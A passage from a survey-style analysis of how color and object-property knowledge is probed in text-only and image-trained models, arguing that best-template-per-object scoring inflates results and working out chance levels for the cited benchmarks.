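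Naming one of eleven colors takes log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits of information, and choosing one of ten templates can supply up to log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. A person who knows the right answer can therefore convey nearly all of it through the choice of template. If we asked the model in the example about an object that nobody had rated, we would get yellow, green and red, with no way to tell which to believe.

Taking a maximum doesn't in itself cause the problem. Janeiro and colleagues give every option its best wording, right or wrong, so their method needs the correct answer only for the final scoring. They also tried giving only the correct answer its best paraphrase, which raised accuracy on the science questions by about 8 points for the smallest models and 14 for the larger ones. Giving only the wrong answers their best paraphrases lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 points. They interpret the rise as knowledge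 that the original wording had concealed. But the fall was about as large, which suggests that much of the rise came from favoring the correct answer. When every option got its best wording, the English model's accuracy on ARC-Easy fell slightly.

CoDa's rule is closer to the unequal version, because it picks the ranking closest to the correct one without doing the same for wrong rankings. To treat the colors equally, it would have to take each color's highest probability under any template and then compare the colors. In the invented case, if the three templates were equally confident, yellow, green and red would tie for every object, and the model would get no credit for distinguishing a banana from a tomato.

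#### The same rule in other fields

Researchers elsewhere use such a rule too, but usually as a ceiling. Any-template accuracy has a simple formula, which *FinExam-10K* (2026) writes out for several methods of answering questions about finance:

accuracy = (1/N) Σ max c(i, b),

where N is the number of questions and c(i, b) is 1 if method b answers question i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The maximum runs over the methods. In a color test, i would be an object and b a template. *FinExam-10K* labels the result an upper bound that uses the correct answers, and keeps it away from every decision about how its own system works.

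The closest parallel to CoDa is a contest in which models predict how a group of people will label a text. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) had a language model predict the distribution of human ratings ten times for each text, then compared several ways of getting one prediction from the ten. The table shows the distance from the human distribution, where lower is better. The rows use different scales, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

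| What people judged | Single prediction | Average of all predictions | Picked by grading the reasoning | Picked for closeness to the human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 0.51 |
| Paraphrase | 1.96 | 1.78 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| Irony | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Whether one text follows from another | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

Picking with the human ratings cuts the error by a third on the paraphrases and by about half or more on the rest. Picking without them, by having the same language model grade the reasoning behind each of its predictions, reduces the error by almost nothing. Averaging cuts it by about 9 percent. Ruiz and colleagues call the last column an analytical tool for finding the ceiling. CoDa's published scores are equivalent to that column.

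#### Luck and fixed answers

When a model's answers vary from run to run, researchers can estimate how much of such a ceiling is luck by choosing the best option on one set of answers and scoring it on another. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) does this for two small language models that answer hard science questions by majority vote. Always using the best number of votes for each question raises the score over a single answer by 14 points for one model and 17 for the other. But the number of votes is chosen and scored on the same answers, which the paper estimates adds 4 to 5 points. That leaves a likely ceiling of 10 to 12 points for the first model and 11 to 14 for the second.

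The overstatement can be smaller. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) makes a similar correction for an ideal method of choosing among language models and finds that the uncorrected estimate overstates answer quality by only 1.2 percent on average.

Neither correction would help much with CoDa. A masked model returns the same probabilities every time it sees the same sentence, so there is no second set of answers to score. Even if there were, splitting the answers in half would only reveal which templates scored well by luck. The model that always says yellow under the first template would say yellow in both halves, and the researcher would still choose that template for the banana.

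### What would random rankings score on CoDa?

Under a single template, a model that orders the colors at random gets an average tau of zero. Under CoDa's rule, its expected score is higher. Paik and colleagues give no chance level for the rule, but we can calculate one from the known spread of both correlations. For random orderings of n colors without ties,

variance of τ = 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)) and variance of ρ = 1 / (n − 1).

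With eleven colors, the standard deviation is 0.23 for tau and 0.32 for rho. Both distributions are close to normal, and the largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best of ten random orderings therefore has an average tau of about 0.36 and an average rho of about 0.49. (CoDa's rule picks by tau and reads rho off the same template, which lowers the rho figure only to about 0.48, since the two measures nearly always agree.)

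Top-1 accuracy also increases, because a ranking with a high tau is more likely to have the right color at the top. By a normal approximation, accuracy rises from 9 percent for one random ordering to about 23 percent for the ordering with the highest tau out of ten.

The table compares these figures with the results of Paik and colleagues. The first three rows show the best versions of each model. The book counts rank colors by how often each color word comes before the object's name in Google Books.

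| Source of the ranking | τ, single-color | τ, multi-color | τ, any-color | Accuracy, single-color | Accuracy, multi-color | Accuracy, any-color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 40.4% | 29.8% | 40.0% |
| RoBERTa | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 42.9% | 33.2% | 36.5% |
| ALBERT | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 34.3% | 26.9% | 35.7% |
| Average of 14 models | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 30.7% | 24.5% | 33.5% |
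| Book counts | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 43.9% | 30.3% | 33.9% |
| Best of ten random orderings | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 23% | 23% | 23% |

The best models score a tau of 0.34 to 0.42 and a rho of 0.40 to 0.53, about what independent random orderings would score. This doesn't mean the models are guessing, because their accuracy is above chance in every group and well above it for single-color objects. However, a template that favors common colors could also produce some of that difference.

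The calculation also assumes that the ten rankings are independent, but rankings from real templates are far from independent. In the table, the average model scores below the random orderings in all three groups. The smallest model in the second release of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, reaches a tau of only 0.18 to 0.21. A model could hardly score so far below the best of ten random rankings unless its own ten rankings were very similar.

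We can adjust for this roughly. If the scores of any two templates have a correlation of r, the expected score of the best of ten is

average score + 1.54 × standard deviation × √(1 − r).

For a model with no knowledge, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the expected tau from 0.36 to 0.25, and a correlation of 0.8 lowers it to 0.16. If the correlation is 0.8 for RoBERTa and its scores have a similar spread, its tau of 0.40 on single-color objects might be an average of 0.24 plus 0.16 from the choice of template. Paik and colleagues don't report how similar the rankings are, so the right correction could be smaller or larger than 0.16.

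Ties in the gold ratings have less effect on the spread of random scores, but they can make a perfect score impossible. In the ruler's ratings, which Hugging Face shows in full, five colors share one value, and two other pairs of colors are also tied. Depending on how the formula for tau treats ties, the standard deviation for a random ordering becomes 0.22 or 0.25 instead of 0.23. If tied pairs count as neither agreement nor disagreement, the highest possible tau for the ruler is 0.78.

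### Two rules, the same answers

ViComTe allows a direct comparison because Zhang and colleagues scored the same models by two rules. In the first, they average a model's distributions over all templates and compare the result with the gold distribution. In the second, called "best template" mode, they take the highest rho any template achieves for the object and count the top answer as correct if any template gets it right. This is a little more generous than CoDa's rule, which uses one template for everything, because the rho and the correct answer can come from different templates.

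The table shows both results for three models. "Copy of Oscar" is the BERT that learned to reproduce Oscar's word predictions from text alone.

| Model | Property | ρ × 100, average | ρ × 100, best | Accuracy, average | Accuracy, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Color | 26.1 | 47.5 | 11.7% | 41.8% |
| BERT-base | Shape | 38.7 | 48.2 | 6.7% | 64.3% |
| BERT-base | Material | 33.7 | 41.9 | 30.0% | 55.3% |
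| Oscar-base | Color | 26.4 | 50.0 | 24.0% | 59.8% |
| Oscar-base | Shape | 45.9 | 52.7 | 53.0% | 89.3% |
| Oscar-base | Material | 38.6 | 46.5 | 43.3% | 74.6% |
| Copy of Oscar | Color | 34.8 | 53.7 | 27.5% | 57.7% |
| Copy of Oscar | Shape | 46.2 | 51.4 | 37.3% | 74.3% |
| Copy of Oscar | Material | 36.1 | 46.0 | 37.7% | 74.6% |

BERT's accuracy on shape rises from 6.7 percent when results are averaged across templates, which is worse than guessing among twelve shapes, to 64.3 percent when the best template is chosen for each object. Zhang and colleagues suspect that reporting bias explains the low figure, because Wikipedia pairs nouns with shapes less often (about 196,000 times) than with colors (331,000) or materials (308,000). That explanation fits poorly with the high figure, unless the high figure has little to do with knowledge, which may be the case. If just one template led BERT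 to answer "round" for everything, BERT would get credit for every round object. We can't tell from the scores alone whether this happened or whether averaging hid something that BERT had learned.

For accuracy, the chance level is easy to work out. A model that guessed independently under each of seven templates would miss the right color every time with probability (11/12)⁷, so its any-template accuracy would be

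1 − (11/12)⁷ = 45.6%.

On color, BERT's 41.8 percent and RoBERTa's 41.6 percent are slightly below this figure. For material, which has 18 candidates, the same calculation gives 33.0 percent, and BERT's 55.3 percent is well above it.

For ALBERT, the seven templates are far from seven independent guesses. At least one template gives the right color for only 13.4 percent of objects, about what we would expect from fewer than two independent guesses. ALBERT probably gives much the same answer whichever template it gets, and its usual answers may also be colors that few objects have. A model like this gains almost nothing from seven attempts, so choosing the best template for each object doesn't help all models equally, even though they all get the same templates.

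A large candidate set removes most of the effect on rank correlations. Visual co-occurrence has 5,939 candidates, and a random ordering of that many words almost always has a rho close to zero. The best of four random orderings would average about 1.3 on the table's scale. BERT's score rises from 4.7 with averaging to 6.1 with the best template, and Oscar's rises only from 9.8 to 10.1. RoBERTa's best-template score of 1.1 is no better than chance.

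#### When the rule decides the ranking

The copy has higher color accuracy than Oscar when Zhang and colleagues average the templates (27.5 to 24.0 percent), but Oscar's is higher when they take the best template for each object (59.8 to 57.7 percent). On material, Oscar leads the copy by almost six points with averaging, but the two tie exactly with the best template. The copy has the higher rho on color under both methods, and Oscar stays ahead of BERT on every measure in the table.

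Treating the average-template score as the true one would not settle the swap, because averaging gives more weight to templates that produce extreme probabilities. In an invented example, two templates give yellow 0.50 and white 0.20 for a banana, and a third gives yellow 0.02 and white 0.95. Two of the three rank yellow first, but the average is 0.45 for white and 0.34 for yellow, so the model's answer is white. BERT's average-template score of 11.7 percent on color could be too low for this reason, and its best-template score of 41.8 percent could be too high because the gold answers were used to choose the template.

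### Any of forty prompts

Jiang and colleagues applied the generous rule to facts, with about 40 prompts for each relation. They counted a fact as correct if any prompt led the model to the right answer, and called this the oracle. The table compares the oracle with the original LAMA templates and with the researchers' best weighted combination of prompts.

| Model | Averaged over | Original template | Weighted templates | Oracle |
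|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Facts | 31.1% | 39.6% | 52.6% |
| BERT-base | Distinct answers | 22.8% | 26.6% | 38.0% |
| BERT-large | Facts | 32.3% | 43.9% | 56.1% |
| BERT-large | Distinct answers | 25.7% | 30.7% | 42.2% |

BERT chooses from its whole vocabulary of some 30,000 tokens here, so 40 random guesses would add only about a tenth of a percentage point. A more serious concern is that a prompt may produce the same answer whatever the subject. Always giving the most common answer for each relation gets 22.0 percent of the facts right, and different prompts can favor different answers, so 40 prompts could cover many of the common ones. When each distinct answer counts equally, the most common answer scores only 2.2 percent, while BERT-base's oracle still reaches 38.0 percent. A single fixed answer per relation can't explain the oracle's score, though a range of fixed answers might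 explain part of it.

The oracle score depends on how varied the prompts are as well as how good each one is. Jiang and colleagues compared two sets of prompts, one containing the original prompt and others taken from Wikipedia sentences, and one containing paraphrases of the original. The best single prompt in the Wikipedia set, chosen on separate facts, scored 31.6 percent, below the 34.1 percent for the best paraphrase. But the Wikipedia set had the higher oracle score, 52.6 percent against 47.9, most likely because its prompts differed more from one another.

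Jiang and colleagues saw the same split when they let BERT rewrite the prompts word by word. The best single prompt fell from 31.9 to 30.2 percent and the weighted combination from 38.1 to 37.5, while the oracle rose from 47.9 to 50.8. They think this suggests that better prompts may be found, but also some overfitting to the training facts. An oracle score can therefore improve while the results achievable in practice get worse. They present the oracle as an upper bound on what their prompts could achieve, not as an estimate of what BERT knows, and conclude from the remaining gap that there is room for better ways of combining answers.

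### One template for the whole dataset

Choosing a single template for all objects is a much milder form of selection than choosing one for each object. Alper and colleagues do this, reporting each model's highest score over ten templates, which they describe as a rough bound on their ability to extract the model's knowledge. This method still uses the correct answers to choose a template, but only once per model and dataset, so it can't pick one template that gives yellow for bananas and another that gives green for spinach.

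Any-template accuracy has a much higher chance level than the accuracy of the best single template. If ten templates each produced random guesses among eleven colors for CoDa's 521 objects, the best template would be right for about 11 percent of the objects, while at least one template would be right for 61 percent.

Even the mild form matters when there are few objects. On Alper and colleagues' 15 fruits and vegetables, one template guessing among nine colors would average 11 percent, and the best of ten independent ones would average about 25 percent. On their 52 words, the best of ten would average about 18 percent. CLIP's best scores on the two sets are 80 and 84 percent, and BERT-base's are 40 and 35 percent, so this kind of luck can't explain the gap between the models.

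Choosing the best template for each word can still change the order of models whose scores are closer together. On the 52 words, CLIP averages 67 percent across the templates and FLAVA averages 52 percent. With the best template for each word, FLAVA scores 88 percent and CLIP 84 percent. FLAVA gains 36 points and CLIP 17 because FLAVA's scores vary more from one template to the next. FLAVA therefore does better under ideal wording, but CLIP can be expected to do better on a new sentence.

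The option that did best on some data probably owes part of its lead to chance, a general problem that statisticians call the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that it arises even when nobody trains the model, as long as the same labels are used both to choose the prompt and to calculate its reported score. This practice is common. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared the published benchmark scores of models that turn text into vectors with the scores they get under a range of plausible prompts, and found that most of the published scores were above the median. The paper calls this prompt hacking, but adds that a developer may have reported the prompt that worked best without intending to game the benchmark.

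Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured how much chance contributes in one such case. They tried 36 alternatives to an instruction for detecting toxic comments and compared their accuracy on the group of comments where the model did worst. The best alternative gained 1.9 points over the original. To estimate the effect of chance, they resampled the test comments 4,000 times, shifted every instruction's gain so that none was truly better than the original, and recorded the largest gain each time. These largest gains averaged 2.7 points, so the best alternative's gain was no larger than chance would produce. Because every instruction was scored on the same resampled comments, this method preserves the similarities between prompts, which the calculation for CoDa leaves out by treating prompts as independent. In another of their tests, where the model judges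 whether one sentence contradicts another, the best prompt's gain was larger than chance would explain.

Zhang and colleagues also chose CLIP's template in ViComTe by its accuracy on the test objects. Color has about 575 test objects, so an accuracy near 64 percent has a standard error of 2 points. Choosing the best of seven equally good templates would therefore overstate accuracy by at most about 2.7 points on average. That is small compared with the 30-point gap between BERT's average-template and any-template accuracy on color.

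### Which conclusions survive?

Scoring models on their best template for each object favors them, so a finding of ignorance is more convincing. Paik and colleagues wanted to show that reporting bias holds text-only models back, and they compared the models with the book counts. The counts give one ranking per object, while the models get the best of ten. The average model still does worse than the counts for single-color objects (a tau of 0.30 against 0.35) and multi-color objects (0.32 against 0.38), and a stricter rule could only widen the gap. For any-color objects the two are level, but the models would probably fall behind there too if they had to use one template.

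One weakness of this comparison is that none of these models learned from Google Books, so its counts are a stand-in for their training text. Color counts from Wikipedia agree less well with people than the Google Books counts do. Their tau is 0.22 for single-color objects, which is lower than the average model's. Whether a model makes reporting bias worse or better therefore depends on the text we compare it with.

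Paik and colleagues' other main finding is that the models agree more with text than with people. They report an average of rho and tau of 0.63 for the book counts in all three groups, compared with 0.40 to 0.43 for the human ratings. Choosing the best template for each object is unlikely to have created a gap of 0.20. If they kept the templates they had chosen for closeness to the human ratings, the selection favored agreement with those ratings, and if they chose again for the book counts, it raised both figures.

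Choosing the best template for each object raises scores for both single-color and any-color objects, possibly by different amounts, so these scores alone don't establish that models do worse on single-color objects. For RoBERTa, the difference in tau between the two groups is 0.02, which is less than its standard error. In the ALBERT row, the single-color figures come from a different version of the model than the figures for the other two groups. The version used for those two groups scores 0.30 on single-color objects, not 0.36.

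Claims that a model does know something need the most caution. For single-color objects, RoBERTa has a higher tau than the book counts (0.40 against 0.35), which by Paik and colleagues' measure would count as partly overcoming reporting bias. But tau was also used to choose the templates. RoBERTa leads on rho too (0.48 against 0.42), but rho nearly always agrees with tau, so choosing templates by tau raises both. RoBERTa does not lead on the other two measures. Its accuracy is 42.9 percent against 43.9 for the counts, and its Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.28 against 0.27, where lower is better. For multi-color and any-color objects, RoBERTa is ahead on all four measures, so some of its advantage there may be real. To find out how much, researchers would have to repeat the selection with the gold answers shuffled among the objects, or choose the templates on one set of objects and score them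 on another.

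## Do models trained on images know more, or do the templates suit them better?

Models that learned from images usually score higher on color tests than models that learned only from text, but the text they learned from also differs. CLIP and Oscar learned from captions as well as images, while BERT learned from Wikipedia and books. Captions may describe colors more fully than other text. They also resemble templates such as "A photo of a [MASK] apple", which could raise a model's score even if it had learned nothing extra about apples. To find out what the images contribute, researchers have to keep both the training text and the wording of the test the same, which is hard to do.

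### One probe for every model

A trained probe reduces the effect of wording, because the template is the same for every object and the labels teach the probe what to look for. Paik and colleagues fitted their probe to GPT-2, RoBERTa and CLIP and tested it on objects that were not in its training set. The table shows the average of ρ and τ, multiplied by 100, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, where lower is better. (The paper gives the size of the smaller training set as 13 objects in one place and 14 in another.)

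| Model | Correlation, 13 objects | Correlation, 311 objects | Divergence, 13 objects | Divergence, 311 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40.7 | 54.0 | 0.178 | 0.137 |
| RoBERTa | 42.7 | 54.9 | 0.185 | 0.123 |
| CLIP | 45.5 | 63.9 | 0.168 | 0.065 |

CLIP's lead over RoBERTa grew from 2.8 points with 13 objects to 9.0 with 311. A probe with 13 examples can probably learn little beyond which colors are common, so the results for 311 objects are better evidence about the models. CLIP's probe needed 165 objects to reach a divergence of 0.1. The other two probes did not reach that level with all 311.

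Zhang and colleagues also used one kind of classifier for all their models, with smaller differences in ρ:

| Model | Color, ρ × 100 | Color, accuracy | Shape, ρ × 100 | Shape, accuracy | Material, ρ × 100 | Material, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 48.0 | 51.4% | 53.2 | 78.4% | 41.3 | 51.1% |
| Oscar | 52.5 | 63.1% | 54.4 | 80.6% | 43.2 | 63.0% |
| CLIP | 51.9 | 63.8% | 54.5 | 79.9% | 42.9 | 63.0% |

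Oscar and CLIP were about 12 points more accurate than BERT on color and material. On shape, they got two or three more of the roughly 140 test objects right. Oscar's training data included Visual Genome, which was also the source of the test's correct answers, but CLIP did equally well without that advantage.

CLIP's color accuracy is higher than BERT's by 11.5 points for single-color objects, 13.1 for multi-color objects and 9.7 for any-color objects. If images help mainly by showing what writers leave unsaid, the lead should be largest for single-color objects, whose colors writers mention least, but it is larger for multi-color objects. The labels may have hidden the expected pattern by correcting some of BERT's reporting bias.

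Zhang and colleagues see a different sign of reporting bias. All three models have their lowest ρ on single-color objects, between 36.8 and 41.0, compared with 56.5 to 62.5 on any-color objects, and the researchers conclude that the bias remains even in models that learned from images. But when an object is nearly always one color, ρ depends mostly on how the model ranks the colors that the object hardly ever has. Measured by accuracy, all three models do best on single-color objects.

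### A larger gap without labels

Alper and colleagues found a much larger gap without training a probe. With the best template for each model, CLIP, OpenCLIP and FLAVA named the right color for 84 to 94 percent of the 52 words. They chose the right shape from three options for 80 to 85 percent of 109 objects. No text-only model exceeded 49 percent on color or 59 percent on shape.

The use of Stroop probing for the image-trained models probably doesn't explain the gap, since BERT and RoBERTa do worse with it than by filling a blank. SBERT, another text-only model, should suit the method well, because its makers trained it to give sentences vectors with meaningful cosine similarities, but it got only 20 percent of the words and 7 percent of the fruits and vegetables right. (It is also a small model, with about a third as many parameters as CLIP's text encoder.)

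Stroop probing also does not help CLIP on every task. When Alper and colleagues had models choose a missing verb from ten options, BERT-base was right 90 percent of the time and CLIP, under Stroop probing, only 13 percent. But BERT-base's accuracy drops to 5 percent when it is also tested with Stroop probing.

Caption-like wording can't account for most of CLIP's lead. Five of the ten color templates put the color directly before the object, as a caption would. The other five state or ask for the color, as in "The natural color of a banana is [\*]". CLIP averages 67 percent over all ten and scores 84 percent with its best. Even if it scored 84 percent on all five caption-like templates, it would still average about 50 percent on the other five. BERT-large averages 28 percent over all ten and scores 49 percent with its best.

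FLAVA averages 52 percent and scores 88 percent with its best template, so the same calculation gives a minimum of 16 percent for the other five templates. Because that is below BERT-base's average of 26 percent, caption-like wording could explain FLAVA's entire lead.

Some image-trained models do little or no better than BERT. When Alper and colleagues gave VisualBERT and LXMERT only text, VisualBERT got 31 percent of the 52 words right and LXMERT got 43 percent, compared with 35 percent for BERT. The missing image may have lowered the two image-trained models' scores, but they also had far less training data than CLIP. VisualBERT learned from 1.7 million pieces of text with images and LXMERT from 9.2 million, while CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of captions and images, which gave it much more text as well as many more images.

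### Could captions explain the difference?

Captions have reporting bias too. Alper and colleagues searched 2.33 billion English captions in LAION for the color word that most often comes directly before each object's name. It is green for "banana" and black for "cherry" and "swan". The most frequent color is right for 55 percent of the 52 words and 71 percent of the fruits and vegetables, leaving out names longer than one word. OpenCLIP, which was trained on LAION, scored 94 and 80 percent. Alper and colleagues conclude that a lack of reporting bias in captions can't be the main reason image-trained models do so well.

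This argument is stronger for the 52 words than for the fruits and vegetables, where the gap is about one object. The caption counts also score higher than BERT-large's best results of 49 and 47 percent, so a text-only model might do better than BERT just by learning from captions. It could also learn from sentences that the counts don't include, such as "a banana with a bright yellow peel".

Other text about images can be a worse source. Paik and colleagues counted the colors in VQA, a large set of questions about pictures, and found that each object's most frequent color was right for only 16.7 percent of single-color objects, compared with 25.3 percent for Wikipedia and 43.9 percent for Google Books. But a question like "What color is the banana?" doesn't state the color, and half of CoDa's objects appear in these questions 25 times or fewer.

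#### Text-only models that learn from captions

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of caption text directly with CaptionBERT, a text-only model that they trained from scratch on captions and image questions from Oscar's training data. They report its results only with the best template for each object, which inflates all the scores below:

| Model | Learned from | Color, accuracy | Shape, accuracy | Material, accuracy |
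|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | General text | 41.8% | 64.3% | 55.3% |
| CaptionBERT | Text about images | 70.0% | 91.4% | 54.6% |
| Oscar | Text about images, with the images | 59.8% | 89.3% | 74.6% |

CaptionBERT, which never received images as input, beats Oscar by ten points on color, and the two are nearly level on shape. On material, however, CaptionBERT does no better than BERT, and Oscar scores 20 points higher than both. In this test, text about images is enough to explain Oscar's advantage over BERT on color and shape, but not on material.

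The test may favor CaptionBERT because its training text includes GQA, a set of questions generated from the same Visual Genome annotations as ViComTe's correct answers. On CoDa, whose human ratings are more independent, CaptionBERT's color rankings were closer to the ratings than BERT's, and Oscar's were closer still. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both the kind of text and the images matter.

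Their soft prompt tuning experiment also helps separate what a model knows from the effect of the prompt's wording, because the tuning adapts the template to each model. The table shows accuracy with answers averaged over templates. The copy is the BERT they trained to imitate Oscar.

| Property | BERT, hand-written | Oscar, hand-written | BERT, tuned | Oscar, tuned | Copy, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
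| Color | 11.7% | 24.0% | 47.4% | 67.9% | 64.6% |
| Shape | 6.7% | 53.0% | 76.1% | 81.3% | 82.8% |
| Material | 30.0% | 43.3% | 45.2% | 66.2% | 66.2% |

Tuning reduces Oscar's lead over BERT on shape from 46 points to 5, so most of that lead probably came from hand-written templates that suited BERT badly. On color and material, Oscar's lead grows from 12 or 13 points to about 21, so poor wording was not the cause there. But the tuning used labels from Visual Genome, a dataset already used in Oscar's training.

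The hand-written templates can even reverse the ranking of the two models. With these templates, the larger version of BERT gave the right color for 30.3 percent of objects, and the larger version of Oscar for only 17.1 percent.

After tuning, the copy does about as well as Oscar on all three properties, although it never had images as input. Oscar's predictions could have passed information from the images to the copy, so this result is weaker evidence for the value of captions than it seems.

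#### The closest match between training texts

Hagström and Johansson compared image-trained models with text-only models that had learned from the same text. They trained a BERT model on CLIP-BERT's 4.7 million captions and questions, without the images. They also trained two text-only models on LXMERT's captions and questions, one starting from BERT and the other from scratch.

There was no significant difference between the image-trained models and the text-only models that had learned from text about images. On Memory Colors, a version of CLIP-BERT that uses CLIP to produce a stand-in for the missing image scored highest, but a BERT trained on LXMERT's text came second, ahead of both LXMERT and VisualBERT. On Visual Property Norms, neither kind of model had a clear advantage, and that version of CLIP-BERT did worse than most of the others. It showed some signs of an advantage on that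 dataset's color questions, so its stand-in images may help mainly with simple properties like color.

However, the BERT that came second on Memory Colors was also trained on some 80 million pieces of general text that were not in LXMERT's training data. Images could have helped LXMERT, but not enough to make up for the missing text. The scores also varied so much between templates that a moderate benefit from images could have gone unnoticed.

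People wrote most text about images while looking at them, so a text-only model trained on it can learn from the images indirectly. For example, it could learn a banana's color from the question "What color is the banana?" followed by the answer "yellow". So even if such text can replace the images, Hagström and Johansson's result doesn't mean that a model could learn the same things from ordinary text.

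### Yellow dandelions and annoying dandelions

Training on images may help with some properties and not others. In *Visualizing the Obvious*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) had models choose adjectives for objects from lists of up to 400. They picked one template for each model using 50 nouns that were not in the test, so the test answers did not affect the choice.

Yang and colleagues had RoBERTa fill in a blank. For CLIP, they replaced [MASK] in "An object with the property of [MASK]" with each adjective and compared the resulting phrase with ten photographs of the object from the web. The table shows how often the top answer was correct on Memory Colors and on two datasets of properties that people associate with objects. The last row combines RoBERTa's and CLIP's rankings.

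| Model | Memory Colors | Feature Norms | Concept Properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 48.6% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| GPT-3 | 74.3% | 37.9% | 47.0% |
| CLIP with photographs | 84.4% | 28.5% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa and CLIP combined | 88.1% | 39.9% | 49.9% |

CLIP is far ahead of RoBERTa on colors but behind it on Concept Properties, which includes many properties that a photograph doesn't show. Yang and colleagues tested the models on the most concrete property of each of 411 nouns, and separately on the least concrete. For a dandelion, these were "yellow" and "annoying", and for a spear, "sharp" and "dangerous". CLIP did better on the concrete properties than on the abstract ones, while RoBERTa and GPT-2 did better on the abstract ones.

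Their combined model uses this difference. If c is how concrete an adjective is, from 0 to 1, its combined rank is

(1 − c) × rank by RoBERTa + c × rank by CLIP.

CLIP therefore has more influence on "yellow" and RoBERTa has more on "annoying". On Feature Norms, the share of nouns the combination gets right is over 11 percentage points higher than for either model alone. Combining RoBERTa with a second text-only model helps much less, presumably because the two make similar mistakes.

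The result supports using pictures for some properties and text for others, but it is weak evidence about what CLIP has learned, because CLIP can get the color of a banana from the ten photographs it is given. GPT-3 had no pictures and still got 74 percent of the colors right, although it was given one solved example and generated its own answers instead of ranking a list. It was also the only text-only model that did better on concrete properties than on abstract ones. The low scores of BERT and RoBERTa are therefore not the limit of what a model can learn from text.

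### Tests without a template

Size is one property that researchers can test without writing a sentence. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the vector for "small" from the vector for "large" and measured the cosine similarity between the result and the vector for each noun:

size score of "bear" = cos(large − small, bear).

Nouns for larger objects generally scored higher in BERT, Oscar and CLIP, although this trend did not always hold for the very largest objects. BERT was trained only on text, so learning from images was not necessary for this association.

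*Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) makes a much broader comparison, with 278 properties and 1,854 objects. The properties come from lists that people wrote about objects, and GPT-4o labelled which of them apply to each object. The researchers trained a linear probe for each property. They gave image encoders photographs of the objects, and gave newer language models ten sentences containing each object's name.

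The main score is F1 minus the F1 expected from guessing. F1 is high only if the probe finds most of the objects with the property and wrongly includes few others. A second test predicts people's ratings of 155 objects on scales such as brightness and pain, and measures the average size of the error.

| Model | Input | Properties, F1 above guessing | Ratings, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, similar to CLIP | Photographs | 50.1 | 0.71 |
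| Gemma | Text | 49.8 | 0.67 |
| CLIP, image encoder | Photographs | 48.4 | 0.74 |
| Swin-V2, trained without captions | Photographs | 47.0 | 0.74 |
| DeBERTa | Text | 45.5 | 0.68 |
| CLIP, text encoder | Text | 43.0 | 0.81 |
| BERT | Text | 33.8 | – |
| GPT-2 | Text | 31.0 | – |

SigLIP leads Gemma by only 0.3 points on the properties, and both Gemma and DeBERTa predict the ratings better than any image encoder. The image encoders trained with captions are generally better than the text-only models at visual properties such as color. More surprisingly, they are often also better at properties related to an object's use.

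The result for CLIP's text encoder is most relevant to the color tests, because CoDa, ViComTe and Alper and colleagues all tested that encoder. It scores 9 to 12 points higher than BERT and GPT-2 but lower than Gemma and DeBERTa. CLIP's advantage in the earlier studies may therefore come partly from comparing it with weak text-only models. These scores cover all kinds of properties, though, so CLIP could still be ahead on color alone.

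Like template results, probe results depend on how the word is presented to the model, and also on which layers are used. Gemma's score was 18.8 when Oneata and colleagues used the bare word and the model's first layer, and 32.8 when they added a space before the word, which changes how the tokenizer splits it. It was 49.8 when they put the word in sentences and averaged its last token's vectors over the later layers. They tried only one such method for GPT-2 and two for BERT, so those models might have scored higher if they had tried more.

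A probe may also learn a different property from the one it is meant to detect. Oneata and colleagues point out that everything in their data that "tastes good" is food, and food is easy to recognize in a photograph. A probe could therefore score well on taste just by detecting food. Across properties, most models scored higher when the objects with the property belonged largely to one category.

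#### Typical colors from gray photographs

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a probe had to predict the typical color of an unfamiliar object from a gray photograph. They compared two encoders that had learned from captions, CLIP and SigLIP, with three that had not:

| Encoder | Learned from captions | Typical color correct, gray photographs |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | No | 43.8% |
| SigLIP | Yes | 42.4% |
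| CLIP | Yes | 41.5% |
| ViT-MAE | No | 40.3% |
| Swin-V2 | No | 40.2% |

All five encoders score well above the 14 percent expected from guessing. The differences between them are small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95 percent confidence interval is 38 to 45 percent for CLIP and 37 to 51 percent for DINOv2. CLIP, which was trained with captions, has no clear advantage, so an encoder doesn't need captions to support this kind of prediction. Size helped more, with accuracy rising steadily from 41.8 percent for the smallest of four DINOv2 versions to 48.0 percent for the largest.

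The color probe seems to rely partly on the object's identity. Chen and colleagues trained a second probe to name the object and checked whether the color probe predicted the typical color of the object the second probe named. It did so in about 55 to 65 percent of cases in the later layers of every encoder except ViT-MAE.

It is harder to say whether the encoders themselves have learned which colors go with which objects. A probe could learn from its labels that leafy things are green and apply this to a vegetable absent from its training data. This might work even with an encoder trained only on grayscale images. Running the same test on such an encoder would show how much of the accuracy depends on the encoder's training on color images.

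Chen and colleagues also asked three generative vision-language models for the typical color of the object in each gray photograph, and ran a probe on the vectors inside the part of each model that produces text:

| Model | Correct when asked | Correct with probe |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo | 44.5% | 42.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 25.6% | 40.6% |
| PaliGemma | 4.1% | 43.2% |

PaliGemma's answers suggest that it knows almost nothing about typical colors, but the probe does as well on it as on Molmo. The question may have suited PaliGemma badly, though we can't tell from the probe whether any question would bring out the right answer.

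### When the picture shows a blue strawberry

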